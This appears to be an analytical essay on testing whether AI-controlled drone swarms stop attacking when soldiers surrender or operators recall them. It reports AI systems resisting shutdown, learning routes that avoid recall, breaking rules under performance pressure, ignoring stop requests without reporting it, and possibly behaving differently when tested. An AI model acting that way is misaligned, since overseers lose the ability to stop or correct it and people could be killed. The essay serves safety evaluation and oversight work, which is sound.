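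Some weapons cannot be called off after launch, so the launch is their last abort point. The Air Force warned in its 1958 memorandum that missiles, unlike bombers, could not be turned back after a false alarm. The Shahed-136, an Iranian attack drone, generally cannot receive new instructions in flight, though some that Russia has used reportedly carry communication equipment.

The drones in a swarm also reach their last abort points at different times. If eight drones arrive two seconds apart and receive the stop when the first is one second from impact, it is too late for that drone, but the second has three seconds, barely enough to turn away, and the other six have longer. The swarm should therefore send the stop even when it cannot save everyone, and keep repeating it until no drone is still heading for the squad.

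## Would a trained controller drop the attack when told to?

A stop that reaches a drone in time still has to change what the drone does. Engineers who write flight software by hand can find and check the lines that handle a stop. A trained controller has no such lines, because its designers only choose a reward or a set of examples, and a training program then adjusts millions of numbers until the behaviour scores well. The controller may have learned to respond to a stop only in situations like those in its training, or even to avoid the situations in which stops arrive.

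Researchers have studied these faults in video games and mathematical models, and more recently have tested whether language models drop a goal when their instructions change, but none of this work involved a weapon.

### The right reward and the wrong lesson

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that software trained on a correct reward can still learn the wrong objective. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the character still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

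During training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same points in every level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. By their definition, the software must score badly in the new situation while behaving more as if it were pursuing some goal than none. A drone that flies skilfully into the wrong person would meet this definition, unlike one that crashes in fog.

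Suppose designers use the reward from the earlier example, with 10 points for hitting a soldier who is still fighting and a 90-point penalty for hitting one who has surrendered. They train the controller on 10,000 simulated attacks. The simulated soldiers shoot, hide and run, but none surrenders because nobody programmed them to, so the penalty never applies. "Hit soldiers who are fighting" and "hit soldiers" earn identical scores in all 10,000 attacks, so training doesn't favor the lawful rule. A reviewer who read only the reward formula would see a heavy penalty for hitting soldiers who have surrendered and might approve the weapon.

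The obvious remedy is to include surrenders in the training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the levels greatly improved the result. The same share here would be 200 of the 10,000 attacks. But surrenders vary more than coin positions do, and two other experiments by Langosco and colleagues suggest that this variety matters. In a maze game, they trained the software to find cheese that was always somewhere near the upper right corner. The software kept using the location as a guide unless the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

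In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers later offered a red line and a yellow gem, the software went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. If all 200 simulated surrenders show a white flag in daylight, a controller could learn to spare people near white cloth and still attack a man with his hands up.

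Training may also fail if surrenders are rare, because most training maximises the average score. Suppose only one simulated attack in 10,000 includes a surrender. A controller that ignores the surrender loses 90 points in that attack, which lowers its average score of about 10 points by only 0.009. Training that ends when the score is nearly perfect may never correct the mistake.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training software to minimise its worst-case regret, which is the difference between the best possible score in a situation and the score the software gets. In the surrender scene, the best score is zero, for holding fire, so attacking has a regret of 90 however rarely the scene occurs. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can happen when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the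 largest expected regret. In simple grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than random variation of the training scenes, though they did not always find the ideal behaviour.

That makes regret a promising way to train for rare surrenders. But the method can only search situations the simulator can produce, so it will not find the fault if the simulated soldiers cannot surrender.

### Learning to fly where the recall cannot reach

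Adding stops to training can create a different fault. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and learns to favour those that lead to more reward. If a stop cuts off the reward, the software may learn to act in ways that make stops less likely.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. When it rains, which is half the time, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is then worth only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which the human did not intend.

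The same arithmetic could apply to a drone. Suppose an attack along the direct route earns 10 points. A detour behind a ridge uses more battery, so that attack earns 9, but the ridge blocks the operator's radio. During training the operator recalls one in five of the drones on the direct route, and a recalled drone earns nothing. Whether the controller learns to prefer the ridge depends on how it estimates the value of a route. Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard methods, which update their estimates towards these targets:

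- **Q-learning:** reward now + γ × (value of the *best* next action)
- **Sarsa:** reward now + γ × (value of the next action *actually taken*)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It can be left out of this example.

Once the drone is on the direct route, its best next action is always to attack, so Q-learning ignores the recalls and values the route at 10. Sarsa includes the times when the operator forced the drone to turn back, so it values the route at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. This is less than the 9 for the route behind the ridge, so the controller flies behind the ridge. The controller has learned to avoid the recall without representing an operator or disobedience.

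Orseau and Armstrong call software safely interruptible if it learns to behave as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and that Sarsa does not. A small change gives Sarsa the property: when an interruption forces an action, the update uses the action the software would otherwise have chosen.

One of the conditions is that the software must keep exploring every possible action, so during learning an interruption must sometimes fail to take effect, with the chance of failure shrinking towards zero. Such failures are harmless in a simulator but unacceptable over a real squad. An army can avoid them by adding the interruption only after training is finished and allowing no further learning in the field.

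Greater intelligence does not seem to rule out safe interruptibility. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They left open whether all practical methods can be safely interruptible, and named policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly, as a doubtful case. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun software with a popular policy search method.

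Safe interruptibility is also the wrong property for handling surrender itself. If engineers treat every surrender as an interruption, the controller learns nothing from it. It will keep choosing to attack people with raised hands, and something else will have to interrupt it every time. The designer therefore has to make the reward depend on surrender but not on the operator's recalls, even when the operator recalls a drone because soldiers have surrendered.

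### When drones learn from each other's recalls

A swarm can fail to be safely interruptible even if every drone in it is. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows down both cars. He does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam's car still obeys him, but he can no longer brake safely, even when there is snow on the road.

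Drones in a swarm could learn to bunch up behind their leader in the same way, until the operator hesitates to recall the leader because the others might crash into it.

El Mhamdi and colleagues show that the danger depends on what each learner can observe. If every learner can observe all the others' actions, a suitable update rule is enough to avoid it. If each observes only its own actions, it mistakes the others' interrupted behaviour for their normal behaviour. They fix this by deleting the experiences affected by an interruption from the training data, which requires each learner to receive a signal when another is interrupted. A simulator can easily provide that signal, but drones that keep learning under enemy jamming may not receive it.

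### The drone that killed its operator

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a conference a now well-known story about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator, who had sometimes withheld permission. News outlets reported it as an experiment. The Air Force said no such simulation had taken place, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment.

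The story is therefore no evidence of what a drone would do. As a thought experiment, it has the same structure as the detour behind the ridge, because a veto lowers the software's score and preventing vetoes raises it. But a controller could only learn to kill its operator in a simulator that allowed the attack and kept awarding points afterwards. It could learn to prefer routes with bad reception in an ordinary simulator, and people reviewing the flights might mistake this for good tactics.

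### Language models that direct drones

Some companies now use large language models as controllers. These models learn mainly from text, and people direct them with written instructions. In February 2026, Scout AI, a Californian defence company, published a video of its Fury software running a ground vehicle and several drones (Scout AI, 2026). The software turned a commander's written objective into a plan, gave each machine its task in ordinary language, and changed the tasks during the mission.

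Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes the demonstration in more detail. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a trained model) planned the mission and delegated it to models with about 10 billion parameters on the vehicle and the drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck.

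The accounts differ on how much control a human had once the mission began. According to Scout AI's statement, the commander approves the plan before it starts and an operator supervises throughout. Jacobs writes that the strike itself happened "without real-time human intervention". When it announced $100 million in new funding in April, Scout AI (2026) itself advertised a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". These accounts could all be true if the operator watched without intervening. None of them describes anyone cancelling a strike or mentions surrender.

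The company has contracts with the US military, but it estimated in Jacobs's report that the system needed at least another year of development. Its chief technology officer said the software is designed to follow rules of engagement. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, pointed out that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably.

New Atlas explains that earlier autonomous systems mostly followed elaborate if-then flowcharts, and that Fury replaces these with a trained model. Reviewers can check a flowchart for a surrender condition and see what action follows, but they have to run a trained model to see how it responds.

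### Keeping a goal and changing it

The most relevant experiments on language models used simulated share trading. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a portfolio for a fictional firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets at the start, gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers ran every test 20 times with different random events and compared the results with runs in which nothing interfered.

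In some tests, emails and news articles pushed the model towards a rival goal. In others, the system prompt instructed the model to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. The model had to check the fund's size itself to determine when to switch back. This is fairly similar to ordering a drone to attack a squad until the squad surrenders.

Arike and colleagues measured two kinds of failure after the switch, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

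- **Drift through action** is the fall in the share of the available budget that goes into the right stocks. If the undisturbed run invests 80 per cent correctly and the test run 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.
- **Drift through inaction** is the excess share of the final portfolio still in the old stocks, which the model should have sold.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, scoring zero for drift through action in all 240 runs that involved a switch, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. After the switch, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones, which its instructions required.

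A swarm controller with the same weakness would stop assigning drones to a squad that had surrendered, but would let the drones already on their way continue the attack. The target list would look correct to the operator.

The researchers also looked for the cause of the drift. A long gap between the instruction and the decision had little effect by itself. Drift grew when they filled the gap with examples of the model behaving in some other way, even when the examples were random text, which suggests that the models were partly continuing a pattern. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so it is tentative. If it is right, a controller whose record contains forty strikes in a row is more likely to strike than one that has just taken off.

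### An edited instruction that some models missed

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading tests on newer models, usually with ten runs of each. Some models came in both a standard version and a "thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Test | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from emails and news for 30 rounds | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
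| Taking over from a model that had drifted | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | The others, to varying degrees |
| Returning to the main goal after 32 rounds | Most of the newer models | Qwen3-235B, both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| A new goal in an edited system prompt | The GPT and Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (standard) |

In the last of these tests, the model pursued profit for 15 rounds. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions and let the model continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This resembles a controller that keeps attacking a surrendered squad after being told to stop, but it may not be the same fault, because nobody told the models that the goal had changed. The new text replaced the old at the top of a long record, and Menon and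 colleagues cannot tell whether the models overlooked it or gave more weight to what they had been doing.

Another test suggests that how an order is delivered matters a great deal. The profit goal stayed in the system prompt, and an ordinary user message directly after it called for lower emissions. The standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 now mostly followed the new message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system prompt in every run, which was correct here because the system prompt has higher authority.

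If an army's software delivers a stop by editing the standing orders, a model like the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 may keep attacking. If the stop arrives as an ordinary message, a model like GPT-5.1 may let the standing orders override it. Engineers would have to choose one channel for the stop, state in the standing orders that the stop takes priority, and test that exact arrangement with the model they intend to use.

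In the takeover test, Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds and then had another model continue from its record. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had withstood the emails and news by themselves, copied the drift. One swarm controller may hand its mission to another, and a backup that inherits a record of drones striking people with raised hands might likewise continue the strikes.

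### Rules under pressure to perform

A controller may also recognise that a rule applies and break it to achieve its goal. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave 12 language models tasks in which following an ethical, legal or safety rule made it harder to score well on a performance measure. Each task had one version that explicitly demanded the result and another that only put the model under pressure to improve its score. The rate of violations ranged from 0 to 62.8 per cent across the models, and most models broke the rules in at least a quarter of cases.

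Some models later judged their own conduct in these tasks to be unethical, so asking a model whether it would spare a soldier who has surrendered is a poor test of whether it would. An army that ranks its swarms by strikes per flight would create the same kind of pressure, because every surrender the controller respects lowers that figure. But the model at the bottom of the range broke no rules, so training does not inevitably produce this behaviour.

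Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some of thirteen language models sometimes resisted being shut down when they had a task to finish. Unclear instructions might explain part of this result, since clearer wording changed the models' behaviour, but some models still resisted after being explicitly told not to.

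### A surrender looks like a distraction

Armies want a controller that keeps its goal when the enemy uses messages to try to stop the attack. An enemy might transmit a false recall, or paint "mission cancelled" on a roof for a drone's camera to read. The emails and news articles in the trading tests are a mild version of such messages, and most models in the 2026 study were better at ignoring them than the models in the 2025 report.

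A surrendering soldier has a lot in common with the distractions that a controller trained in this way learns to ignore. He is outside the chain of command, he wants the attack to end, and his message reaches the controller through its surroundings rather than its orders. The more thoroughly designers train the controller to ignore distractions, the greater the risk that it will also ignore a surrender.

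Menon and colleagues' second setting, a simulated hospital emergency room, shows how a test can reward a model for sticking to its instructions when it shouldn't. The models were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages from the administration and the deaths of patients put pressure on them to change course, and each patient in critical condition had a 20 per cent chance of dying in each round. A model that began to rank patients by how ill they were got a worse score. Most of the recent models kept to the insurance rule. That is a good result if the aim is obedience, but it would be a bad sign in a controller that has to depart from its orders because of what is happening to people.

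A controller can in principle meet both demands. GPT-5.1 withstood the emails and news, and it also adopted the new goal when the researchers edited its system prompt. A controller needs a way to tell which events should change its goal. For a recall, the designer can use a digitally signed message that the enemy cannot forge, which Orseau and Armstrong mention as one way to trigger an interruption. A surrendering soldier cannot send a signed message, so the standing orders have to name surrender as a reason to stop, and the training has to include surrenders alongside tricks that the controller should ignore. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, "the squad is still fighting" has to be part of the goal from the start, or the controller will treat a surrender as an argument against its goal.

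### From share portfolios to weapons

The trading experiments are weak evidence of how often a drone would fail to stop. The models chose between two clearly stated goals in text, without a camera or a deadline of a few seconds. Arike and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy a model with such simple goals under such persistent pressure, and they advise against using their tests to compare future models. Results also varied with the setting. Most of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini recovered fully in the emergency room setting, but many did not in the trading simulation.

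Military models also differ from the ones in these studies. According to Jacobs, Scout AI's chief executive told Wired that the company retrains general models for mission planning and perception. Retraining could teach a model to respect surrender, but it could also weaken whatever reluctance to harm people the original model had. The models on board the vehicle and drones had about 10 billion parameters, compared with 235 billion for Qwen3-235B, which did badly in three of the four tests in the table. Size is not the only factor, but these results give no reason to expect a small model in a drone to do better.

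Menon and colleagues' study does not cover any model released in 2026. Its newest are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Later models may well do better, since all the models in the 2025 report drifted to some extent, while nearly all the newer ones withstood the same emails and news. The newer models were therefore better at holding a goal, but they were less consistent when they had to change one. Tests on military tasks would be better evidence than either study.

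The experiments do provide a list of faults to look for. A controller may stop assigning new attacks without cancelling the old ones, continue a pattern from its own record or another controller's, or miss an order because of where it appears.

Engineers can make the operator's stop independent of the trained controller. According to Scout AI, Fury sends commands to each vehicle without altering the flight controller underneath. A separate program at the flight controller's level could receive the signed recall, ignore any further commands from the language model and fly the drone away. Engineers would need to write and test the break-off manoeuvre in advance, because a drone that merely cut its engines might fall on the people it was meant to spare. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, the interruption also replaces the controller's behaviour, without relying on the controller to comply.

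The separate program can act only on a stop message it receives. If the language model is the only part of the system that monitors the squad, it may never send that message if it gives surrender too little weight. The drone therefore needs a surrender detector with its own access to the camera and its own connection to the program that turns the drone away. The trained controller would still choose the route, so engineers would have to check that it does not favour approaches where the camera has a poor view and the radio does not work.

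## How a test could show whether the attack stops

Before an army sends a swarm against infantry, testers could stage surrenders in front of the drones and count how often they stop attacking. Nobody appears to have published such a test for any weapon. The closest published work tests whether language models respect the law of war in written battle scenarios, or whether they stop an ordinary task when an operator tells them to.

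### Law-of-war tests that leave out surrender

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 written scenarios drawn from wars since 1945. Each model played a commander and wrote a plan of attack, and three language models marked the plans against checklists written by experts in military law. The main legal measure, the compliance score, is the share of opportunities to break a legal rule in which the model followed it.

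Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0 per cent. The three large open models scored between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent, and the three small models, which can run on a laptop, scored between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27 per cent, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 per cent, and restricted weapons 11 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent were miscellaneous.

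The dilemmas that Li and colleagues list include human shields, cultural sites and military targets beside protected buildings, but none covers people who have surrendered. The one scenario they print is about rebels holding an office block next to a maternity hospital. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model would call off an attack when its target surrenders.

One of their other results does bear on a swarm. Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactics fell from 0.84 to 0.48 when they replaced 40 per cent of the facts in a scenario with conflicting reports, but only to 0.74 when they removed the same share. When reports conflicted, the models tended to pick one and ignore the other. A swarm's controller would face a similar conflict if drone A reported a surrender while an older picture from drone B still showed rifles.

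*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation and made at least one in 66.7 per cent of its simulations. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90 and made at least one in 16.7 per cent, and GPT-4o was in between.

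Those percentages look worse than they are, because the six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation and half the options were strikes. The trend over time is more useful to a tester. The average expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test would have made the models look safer.

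In Drinkall's simulation, countries can choose a temporary ceasefire or peace talks, but they cannot surrender or accept a surrender. Every strike targets a place or an object, such as an airbase or a warship, so the simulation cannot represent a soldier who raises his hands.

### A stop request in the middle of a task

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models stop when told to. The researchers took recordings of models at work, cut each one off partway through, inserted a request to stop, and gave the result to the model under test. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for the request's digital signature to be checked.

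The recordings covered fixing software bugs, doing tasks at a command line, and helping real programmers in conversation. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 recordings of each kind of work, with six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. No model complied every time, and the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of the bug-fixing tests, 3.6 per cent of the command-line tests and 1.4 per cent of the conversation tests.

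Before adding the signature, the researchers ran a smaller set of tests with plain stop requests that the models could not verify. They also hid a stop request in files that the models read while working, as an attacker might. The correct response in those cases was to carry on.

| Model | Ignored a genuine stop, signature available | Ignored a genuine stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
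|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The table covers only command-line work. When there was no signature, the models that ignored the fewest genuine requests were mostly the easiest to fool with planted ones. A swarm that responds to raised hands has the same problem, because a gesture can't carry a signature.

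The models' reasons for carrying on varied with the kind of work. In 38.6 per cent of the command-line failures, the model complained that the request looked suspicious, though few of those models had asked for the signature check. In between 12 and 26 per cent of failures, depending on the kind of work, the model said that the task mattered more. In 14.4 per cent of the bug-fixing failures, it wrote that it had nearly finished. When a request mentioned that the computing budget was almost gone, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

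In the conversation tests, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine. In the bug-fixing and command-line tests, most of the failing models kept issuing commands without reporting it. A swarm test therefore has to record where the drones fly, because the controller's messages may not show that it has ignored a stop.

Biyani and colleagues did not test a weapon, and they blocked the models' commands, so their tests cover only the immediate response to a stop request. They point out that a model would pass even if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. But their method would suit a language model that directs drones. Testers could record simulated missions, cut them at ten points, and insert either a signed recall or a camera report of soldiers with raised hands. Thousands of these tests would cost little because no drones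 have to fly.

### Every scene twice

A swarm may turn away from surrendering soldiers for reasons unrelated to the surrender. To rule this out, testers can run each scene twice, starting both runs with the same positions, weather, battery levels and random events. The soldiers raise their hands 20 seconds before the first drone would strike in one run and keep fighting in the other.

| Run with surrender | Run without surrender | Likely explanation |
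|---|---|---|
| Drones stop | Drones attack | The surrender stopped the attack |
| Drones attack | Drones attack | The surrender made no difference |
| Drones stop | Drones stop | Something else stopped the attack |
| Drones attack | Drones stop | The surrender made the soldiers easier to hit |

The last row is possible because people who surrender often leave cover.

If the drones stopped in 90 of 100 runs with a surrender and in 35 of 100 matching runs without one, the surrender added only 55 stops. Testers who ran only the surrender scenes might report a 90 per cent success rate.

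Testers should also vary when the soldiers surrender, from a minute before impact to after the last abort point. The results below are invented. They are for two designs, each attacking with a single drone that can disarm its warhead. The drone's last abort point is about 1.7 seconds before impact.

| Surrender before impact | Design A stops | Design B stops |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% | 70% |
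| 10 seconds | 95% | 70% |
| 5 seconds | 60% | 69% |
| 3 seconds | 10% | 65% |
| 1 second | 0% | 0% |

Both designs average slightly over 50 per cent, but they have different faults. Design A recognises nearly every surrender if it has enough time, so a slower final approach would save many people. Design B reacts quickly but misses three surrenders in ten however early they come, so a slower approach would not help it.

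The one-second runs are still worth doing with a full swarm, because the later drones have time to turn away.

Timing also affected the language models in Biyani and colleagues' bug-fixing tests. Failures to stop rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, and from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The command-line tests did not follow this pattern. A controller that tends to complete a nearly finished task would be most dangerous in the last seconds of an attack, so testers should schedule many of the surrenders then.

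### What to count

The main measure is the share of attacks that stop after a surrender. An attack should count as stopped only if no drone hits the people who surrendered, because one drone can harm them even if the others turn away.

Testers should also measure the delay between the surrender and the moment each drone turns away. They should count a run without a stop as a failure, because averaging only the completed stops can make unreliable software look better. For example, a version that stops after one second in half the runs and never stops in the rest would look three times as fast as a version that always stops, after three seconds on average. Testers should report the slowest stops as well as the typical ones. If one stop in twenty takes nine seconds, a soldier who surrenders eight seconds before impact has a one in twenty chance of being hit.

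A third measure is re-engagement, when another drone attacks people whom the first one spared. Testers will miss it if they end the run as soon as the first drone turns away. Each run should continue until every drone has landed, crashed or used up its battery, and some runs should include a drone that regains contact late and still has an old target list.

Finally, testers need to count needless stops, which are runs in which the drones break off although no one has surrendered. Without this count, a swarm that never attacked anyone would score perfectly on the other three measures, even though no army would buy it. The testers should publish this count alongside the share of attacks stopped, for every detection threshold the army might use.

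### Finding the cause

When a swarm fails, the testers have to find out whether the cause was recognition, the objective, the radio links or obedience. They can do this by repeating the failed scenes and supplying the correct information at successive points in the system. The figures are invented and assume 1,000 runs, each with a surrender 20 seconds before impact.

| What the testers supply | Attacks that continue | Cause of the difference |
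|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | |
| The true surrender signal, to the drone with the best view | 250 | Recognition: 150 |
| The same signal, to every drone | 90 | Radio links: 160 |
| An explicit stop order, to every drone | 20 | Objective: 70 |

In the second row, the software is told of the surrender, so it doesn't have to recognise it. In the third, the radio links no longer affect the result. In the fourth, the controller gets a direct order, so the weight its objective gives to surrender no longer affects the result either. As long as the drones had time to turn, the 20 attacks that still continue are failures to obey. This army should improve its radio links and cameras before it works on the controller's failures to obey orders.

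However, one fault can hide another. If the objective ignored surrender completely, the first three rows would all show 1,000 attacks, and a careless reader might conclude that the cameras and radios worked perfectly. The testers should therefore check the logs to see whether each drone recorded the surrender and received the message. The test requires the manufacturer to build in a way to supply the signal and read the logs, which would be hard to add to a finished weapon.

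Li and colleagues could use a similar step. They found that models that mentioned more of the applicable legal rules also broke fewer of them, and concluded that most violations came from failing to notice a rule. A correlation across nine models is weak evidence for this, since better models may do better at both. The researchers could test their conclusion directly by telling each model which rules apply and then counting the remaining violations.

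*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a test of obedience for military AI agents. A panel of operators writes typical instructions, including orders to abort, and records what each one means. Evaluators give the instructions to the agent in both ordinary and manipulated situations, and score the gap between the intended meaning and the agent's behaviour from 0 to 1. Orders to abort need a separate score, because an agent that followed 99 instructions perfectly and completely misread one order to abort would have an average gap of only 0.01.

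### Partial, false and withdrawn surrenders

A test that used only eight soldiers with their hands up would be too easy. Testers also need harder cases, and they should write down the correct response to each one before any drone flies. Otherwise an army could see the results and then decide that whatever the drones did was reasonable.

- Five of the eight soldiers surrender and three keep shooting. The drones must not target the five. Whether they may attack the other three depends on the warhead and how close together the soldiers are.
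- The soldiers raise their hands, wait for the drones to turn away, and start shooting. After the first hostile act, the drones may attack only whoever is shooting.
- A soldier who has surrendered lowers his arms because they are tired. In a matching run, he lowers them to pick up his rifle and aim it. Only the second soldier has withdrawn his surrender.
- The testers cut the link to the operator before the surrender in some runs and after it in others. In further runs, they jam only three of the eight drones. The correct response follows from the rules that the army has set for lost links, such as an expiring permission.
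- The enemy transmits a forged order to stop. The drones should reject the order but continue to watch for a real surrender.

Some scenes must also differ from everything in the controller's training, to catch wrong lessons like the one the CoinRun software learned. The testers should keep these scenes secret, because developers who have seen a scene can train on it, and a good result is then much weaker evidence of how the controller will behave in new situations.

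Neither the drones nor people will always behave predictably in the awkward cases, so careful human pilots should fly the same scenes by remote control. Their results would show whether a failure is specific to the software or the scene is too hard for anyone.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the drones stop in all 300 surrender scenes. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If each attack has a probability *p* of continuing after a surrender, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is:

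(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 per cent and *n* is 300, the chance of seeing no failures is about 5 per cent. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence, 300 trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly this limit. If 1,000 squads surrendered in a war to a swarm that had passed this test, it might still attack ten of them.

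| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, the count for the new version should start again from zero, because the other 299 trials tested the old software and the fix may have introduced a new fault.

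A good swarm can also fail this test. With a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, it has only a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. An army that wants to avoid rejecting good designs needs more trials and should decide in advance how many failures to allow.

The word "independent" matters a great deal. Running one scene 300 times with slightly different wind would mostly repeat the same trial. If testers run *m* versions of each scene, and the results within a scene have a correlation of ρ, the *n* trials are worth about:

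*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

With 30 scenes, ten versions of each and a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same scene, the 300 trials provide only about as much information as 55 independent ones. The highest failure rate the test cannot rule out rises from 1 per cent to more than 5 per cent. For the same reason, eight drones in one attack do not count as eight independent trials. Biyani and colleagues accounted for this by grouping responses by task when they calculated their margins of error.

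The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test. An army that wanted 300 trials for every combination of five kinds of weather, four distances and three gestures would need 18,000 runs, or 36,000 with a matching run for each.

### Simulators and field trials

Only a simulator can provide that many runs. It can also restart a scene from exactly the same conditions, which makes the matched pairs possible, and it puts nobody in danger. But it reproduces only the smoke, radio interference and human behaviour that its programmers included. A detector that does well on computer-generated people may do much worse on real ones, as happened in the rescue-drone research.

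In a field trial, volunteers can surrender to real drones that carry no warheads and pull up at a safe height. Testers can use heated dummies with moving arms for the last seconds of the attack, which the trial with volunteers leaves out. Wind and light change between flights, so the two runs of a pair will never match exactly. Testers can partly make up for this by randomizing which run comes first and flying more pairs.

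Field trials can also show whether to trust the simulator. If the same 100 scenes produce 2 failures in the simulator and 15 in the field, the simulator is too easy, and running thousands more simulations would not fix that. If the two agree across weather, distance and jamming, the army has more reason to rely on simulated results for conditions it could not stage outdoors.

The test should use the same software that will fly, running on the same computer. Small computers often need a compressed model, which stores its numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to four bits per number, its compliance score fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. Compression made it faster, but it still took an average of 17.1 seconds to decide. If the squad raised their hands 20 seconds before impact, the first drone would have 2.9 seconds left after deciding.

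### Systems that can recognise a test

A language model may behave better when its input looks like a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each recording was to come from an evaluation. The bug-fixing and command-line tasks scored above 0.9 even before the stop request. The real conversations scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, so the request made them look more like tests. In a separate comparison, real conversations from ordinary use scored 0.81, so the judges often gave high scores to conversations that were not evaluations.

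These are the opinions of outside judges, so they do not prove that the tested models recognised anything or changed their behaviour, but they do suggest that testers should start from recordings of real missions. Testers could insert surrenders at different points, include many recordings in which nothing unusual happens, and check whether the controller behaves differently when they remove obvious signs of a test.

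A controller without language ability can also behave differently in a test. If every simulated soldier who surrenders has the same unnaturally smooth arms, the controller may learn to respond to the arms, and it would then ignore the surrender of real soldiers. A field trial would reveal this fault, but keeping the test secret would not.

### Mathematical proof, and monitoring in use

A short program that blocks attack commands after a valid stop may be simple enough for engineers to prove that it works for every possible sequence of messages. Trials cannot show this, because even 30,000 trials without a failure could miss a rare sequence that causes one. With that proof, testers could use more of their trials to check surrender recognition and radio links, which no proof can cover.

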